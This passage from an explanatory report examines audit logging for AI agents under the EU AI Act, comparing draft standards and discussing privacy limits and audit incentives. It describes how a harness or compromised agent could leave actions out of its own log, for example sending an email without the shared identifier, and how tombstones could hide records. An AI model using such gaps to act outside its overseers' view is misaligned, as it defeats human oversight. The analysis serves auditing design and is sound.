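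The retention duty in both articles also covers only logs under the company's control, as the European Commission's *Article 26* states for deployers. The mail provider's record of the clerk's reminders would be the best check on the agent's log, but Article 26(6) doesn't require the company to obtain or preserve it. If the provider deletes its record after 30 days and the agent's log is kept for six months, nobody can test the log's completeness for most of that time. A company can avoid this by exporting the provider's records regularly, or by agreeing with the provider to keep them longer. Auditors would have more reason to trust the second arrangement, because the company never handles the records.

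Penalties for misleading regulators might do more than Article 12 to make logs complete. Under the amended Act, the EU's AI Office can fine the operators it supervises directly if they answer a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It can also inspect their premises, copy their records, appoint outside auditors and order them to preserve data. A company that expects such a request has a reason to find gaps in its log before the AI Office does. But the AI Office can identify an email missing from the log only if another record contains it, so these powers are most useful where an independent record exists.

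Existing financial rules may apply to some agents regardless of when the AI Act applies. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, cite the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the EU's payment services directive as rules that require payments to be attributable, authorized and auditable. Ordinary logs often show only that a payment took place, not who approved it.

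### What the standards and drafts add

A *harmonised standard* is one that the EU has formally recognized for a particular law. A company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, so such a standard could supply the detail missing from Article 12.

Two candidate standards are in preparation: the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1. According to ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, ISO/IEC 24970 describes capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment.

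iTeh Standards' January 2026 catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970. That would leave less than six months before the first logging duties apply.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has several relevant drafts. AIMS, a draft on agents' identity and authorization, comes from an IETF working group. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format, and Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose an architecture for collecting records from several parties. The last two are individual submissions, which anyone can make. None of the three creates a legal duty, even where it uses the word "must".

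| Document | Latest known status | Tamper evidence | Completeness or an independent writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | In final production in June 2026 | Not mentioned in the public summary | Not mentioned in the public summary |
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft, out for comment in June 2026 | Unclear from public descriptions | Unclear from public descriptions |
| AIMS | IETF working-group draft, version 00 | Required | The minimum fields can't reveal an unrecorded action |
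| Agent Audit Trail | Individual IETF draft, version 01, August 2026 | Hash chain required, signatures optional | Independent writer recommended at higher trust levels |
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz's architecture | Individual IETF draft, version 00, May 2026 | Available through an optional public log | Separate auditing service, plus records from the services the agent uses |
| NIST AI 300-1 and AI 200-2 | Initial public drafts | Outside their subject | Outside their subject |
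| OWASP guidance on agents and MCP | Published | Warns against storing logs only locally | Asks for the arguments of tool calls, which helps with matching |

ISO/IEC 24970 may have reached a later stage since June, when ISO expected production to take up to seven weeks, but StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it as a final draft in September.

The two NIST drafts don't give guidance on agent logs. AI 300-1 covers documentation for models and datasets and leaves whole systems to future work, while AI 200-2 covers evaluation. NIST's older catalogue of security controls is more useful because its control AU-5 at least requires an alert when logging fails.

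#### AIMS

AIMS has the clearest requirement for tamper evidence, but its minimum record can omit the information an investigator most needs. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the seven required fields include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect. A compliant log could therefore show that the agent sent an email but not who received it. OWASP's guidance recommends logging these arguments, so a developer who follows both would have a better record.

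Under AIMS, which is stricter about approvals, a confirmation in the agent's own interface doesn't count as authorization unless it is tied to a grant from an authorization server. This separates the approval from the harness, which could record a click that never happened.

#### Agent Audit Trail

Sharif's draft format would make it easier to see what a log can prove, because each record must show whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action. For high-risk systems, the draft requires a record before the agent sends a message, changes a database, moves money or delegates a task, and a second record of the outcome afterward. This is close to write-ahead recording, although the draft doesn't make clear that the first record must be safely on disk before the action starts.

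The first record of each session should also show whether the agent or another component writes the log. Five trust levels describe how well the agent can prove its identity. At the lowest two, the agent may write its own records. At the other three, an independent component should write them, but "should" in such drafts allows exceptions.

The draft accepts several kinds of independent component, some more useful than others. A gateway that forwards the agent's traffic observes each message itself. An external monitor that only receives notifications of actions also qualifies, but if the harness sends those notifications, it can leave out an email without the monitor detecting it. A company under audit that runs the recorder may have an incentive to omit or alter records, so the draft is too optimistic in claiming that an independent recorder has none.

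The draft is also a poor guide to compliance, so developers should check its legal statements against the Act. It gives August 2026 as the start of the logging duties, although the amendment had already postponed them when this version appeared. It wrongly states that Article 12(2) requires logs to conform to recognized standards, and it describes ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on logging, as one on the life cycle of AI systems. These errors don't affect the log format.

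#### An architecture with several writers

In Kuehlewind and Birkholz's design, the user's software, the agent and the services it uses each write their own records. For the reminder to Brown, the user's software would record the clerk's request and approval, the agent would record its decision, and the mail provider would record the message it received. The request carries a shared identifier so that an auditor can link the three records.

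A separate auditing service collects and signs the records because, according to Kuehlewind and Birkholz, an agent that records itself "can produce useful telemetry" but can't by itself provide proof that a third party has to accept. Optionally, the service can also register records in a public append-only log or collect evidence about the software that produced them.

The design is the most promising of the drafts for completeness, because the mail provider would record an email even if the harness didn't. Its weak point is the shared identifier. If a compromised harness sends an email without the identifier, the provider may be unable to connect the message with the agent's run. An auditor would then need another way to identify the sender, such as a mail account that only the agent uses.

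The draft also permits the agent's host process to act as the recorder. It describes this as a risk and offers two remedies, an independent recorder or registration in the public log. Only an independent recorder helps if the host process never recorded an email.

None of these documents goes as far as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, which proposes that every claim should name the records that would settle it and who writes those records. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, but it is a scientific document and is not binding.

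### Privacy limits on a second record

The gateway's log of the clerk's reminders is also a list of people who owe the company money. An independent record is a second copy of this list, with its own administrators and risk of a leak.

The AI Act doesn't exempt such copies from privacy law. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Article 2(7), under which EU data protection law still applies to personal data that companies process to meet the Act's requirements. The main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires a company to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, restrict access to it, and delete it when the purpose ends.

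For the email agent, this leads to fairly simple limits:

- *Fields:* the gateway records the recipient, time, attachment fingerprint, message ID, sending program and result. It leaves out the text of the reminder.
- *Access:* an auditor can read the entries for the period under review. Developers who debug the agent use a separate trace.
- *Retention:* the gateway's log and the agent's log cover the same period, and the company deletes both when it ends.

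The company should keep the agent's log and the gateway's log for the same length of time, because an auditor needs both to test for completeness. If it keeps the agent's log for a year but the gateway's for six months, the auditor can't check the older half of the agent's log against the gateway's. The company is then holding six extra months of personal data that provide much weaker evidence.

#### Fingerprints instead of data

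Sharif's format is stricter and prohibits raw inputs and outputs in the log. The harness records only a fingerprint of each tool's arguments. If the mail provider supplies the exact arguments of a disputed email, an auditor can compute the fingerprint and look for it in the log. But an auditor who doesn't know which email to look for can't search the log for unfamiliar recipients.

Fingerprints may not hide much either. Suppose a company has 500 customers and its log contains a plain fingerprint of each recipient's address. Anyone with the customer list can compute all 500 fingerprints almost instantly and see who received a reminder. A message authentication code, which requires a secret key, limits this to people who hold the key. Even then, the fingerprints may count as personal data, and Sharif asks companies to consider them when someone requests erasure.

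The AI Act requires some logs to contain personal data. Under Article 12, biometric systems must record the input that produced a match and identify the people who verified it, although Sharif states that the Act's logging rules don't require companies to retain personal data. Sharif also recommends replacing human operators' names with a role, but a role might not be enough to identify the people who verified a match.

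#### Erasing a record from a hash chain

The GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased. Erasing a record breaks a hash chain, because the next record contains the fingerprint of the original. Sharif's remedy is to replace the record with a *tombstone*, which keeps its number, time and place in the chain but not its contents. The tombstone also stores the original fingerprint so that verification software can accept the break.

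This preserves the chain, but a company could misuse it by replacing the record of an embarrassing email with a tombstone that cites a privacy request. The log would still verify. An auditor would see that someone had removed a record but not whether a customer had really requested the removal. The company should keep evidence of each request in a separate system, and an outside party could approve each erasure. Another option is to keep personal data encrypted outside the chain and destroy the key on request, as Agent Flight Recorder can do for whole batches.

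### More audits can lead to more concealment

When a law requires logs and audits, companies may hide evidence as well as behave better. More frequent audits can deter some violations but increase concealment of the rest, so the benefit of auditing depends on whether the evidence survives. This argument is theoretical, not based on measurements of how companies behave.

An example with invented numbers shows how both effects can occur together. Suppose 100 companies each have one chance to break a rule, with gains spread evenly between €0 and €100,000. A company is fined €100,000 if an audit finds evidence. It can spend €15,000 on concealment, which destroys the evidence 60% of the time.

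If the regulator audits 20% of companies, an open violation costs an average of €20,000 in fines. A concealed one costs €23,000, made up of €15,000 for the concealment and €8,000 in expected fines. No company therefore conceals a violation, and the 80 companies that would gain more than €20,000 break the rule openly.

If the regulator audits 50% of companies, an open violation costs €50,000 on average but a concealed one costs only €35,000. The number of companies breaking the rule falls to 65, and all of them now conceal it. An independent record that the company can't destroy would make concealment pointless, so only the 50 companies with more than €50,000 to gain would break the rule.

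| Share of companies audited | Can companies destroy the evidence? | Violations | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | 80 | 16 |
| 50% | Yes | 65 | 13 |
| 50% | No | 50 | 25 |

When companies can destroy the evidence, the regulator finds one violation in five at either audit rate, even though the higher rate is more than twice the lower. With an independent record, it finds half of them at the higher rate. At the lower rate, an independent record would change nothing because no company conceals evidence. Independent records and frequent audits therefore work best together.

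The example assumes that companies know the audit rate and consider only money, that an audit always finds surviving evidence, and that missing evidence has no consequences. Real companies also worry about their reputation, and employees may refuse to destroy records. A harness that fails to log an email makes concealment cheaper than in the example, because the company only has to leave the fault unfixed.

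The assumption about missing evidence is the easiest to change. If a customer can only reach the verdict "undecidable" when records are missing, and that verdict has no consequences, losing the records protects the company. A contract could require the company to keep a complete gateway log and pay a penalty for any gap. This would sometimes punish an honest company for a failed disk, so the penalty should be smaller if the company reports the gap promptly and can show what caused it.
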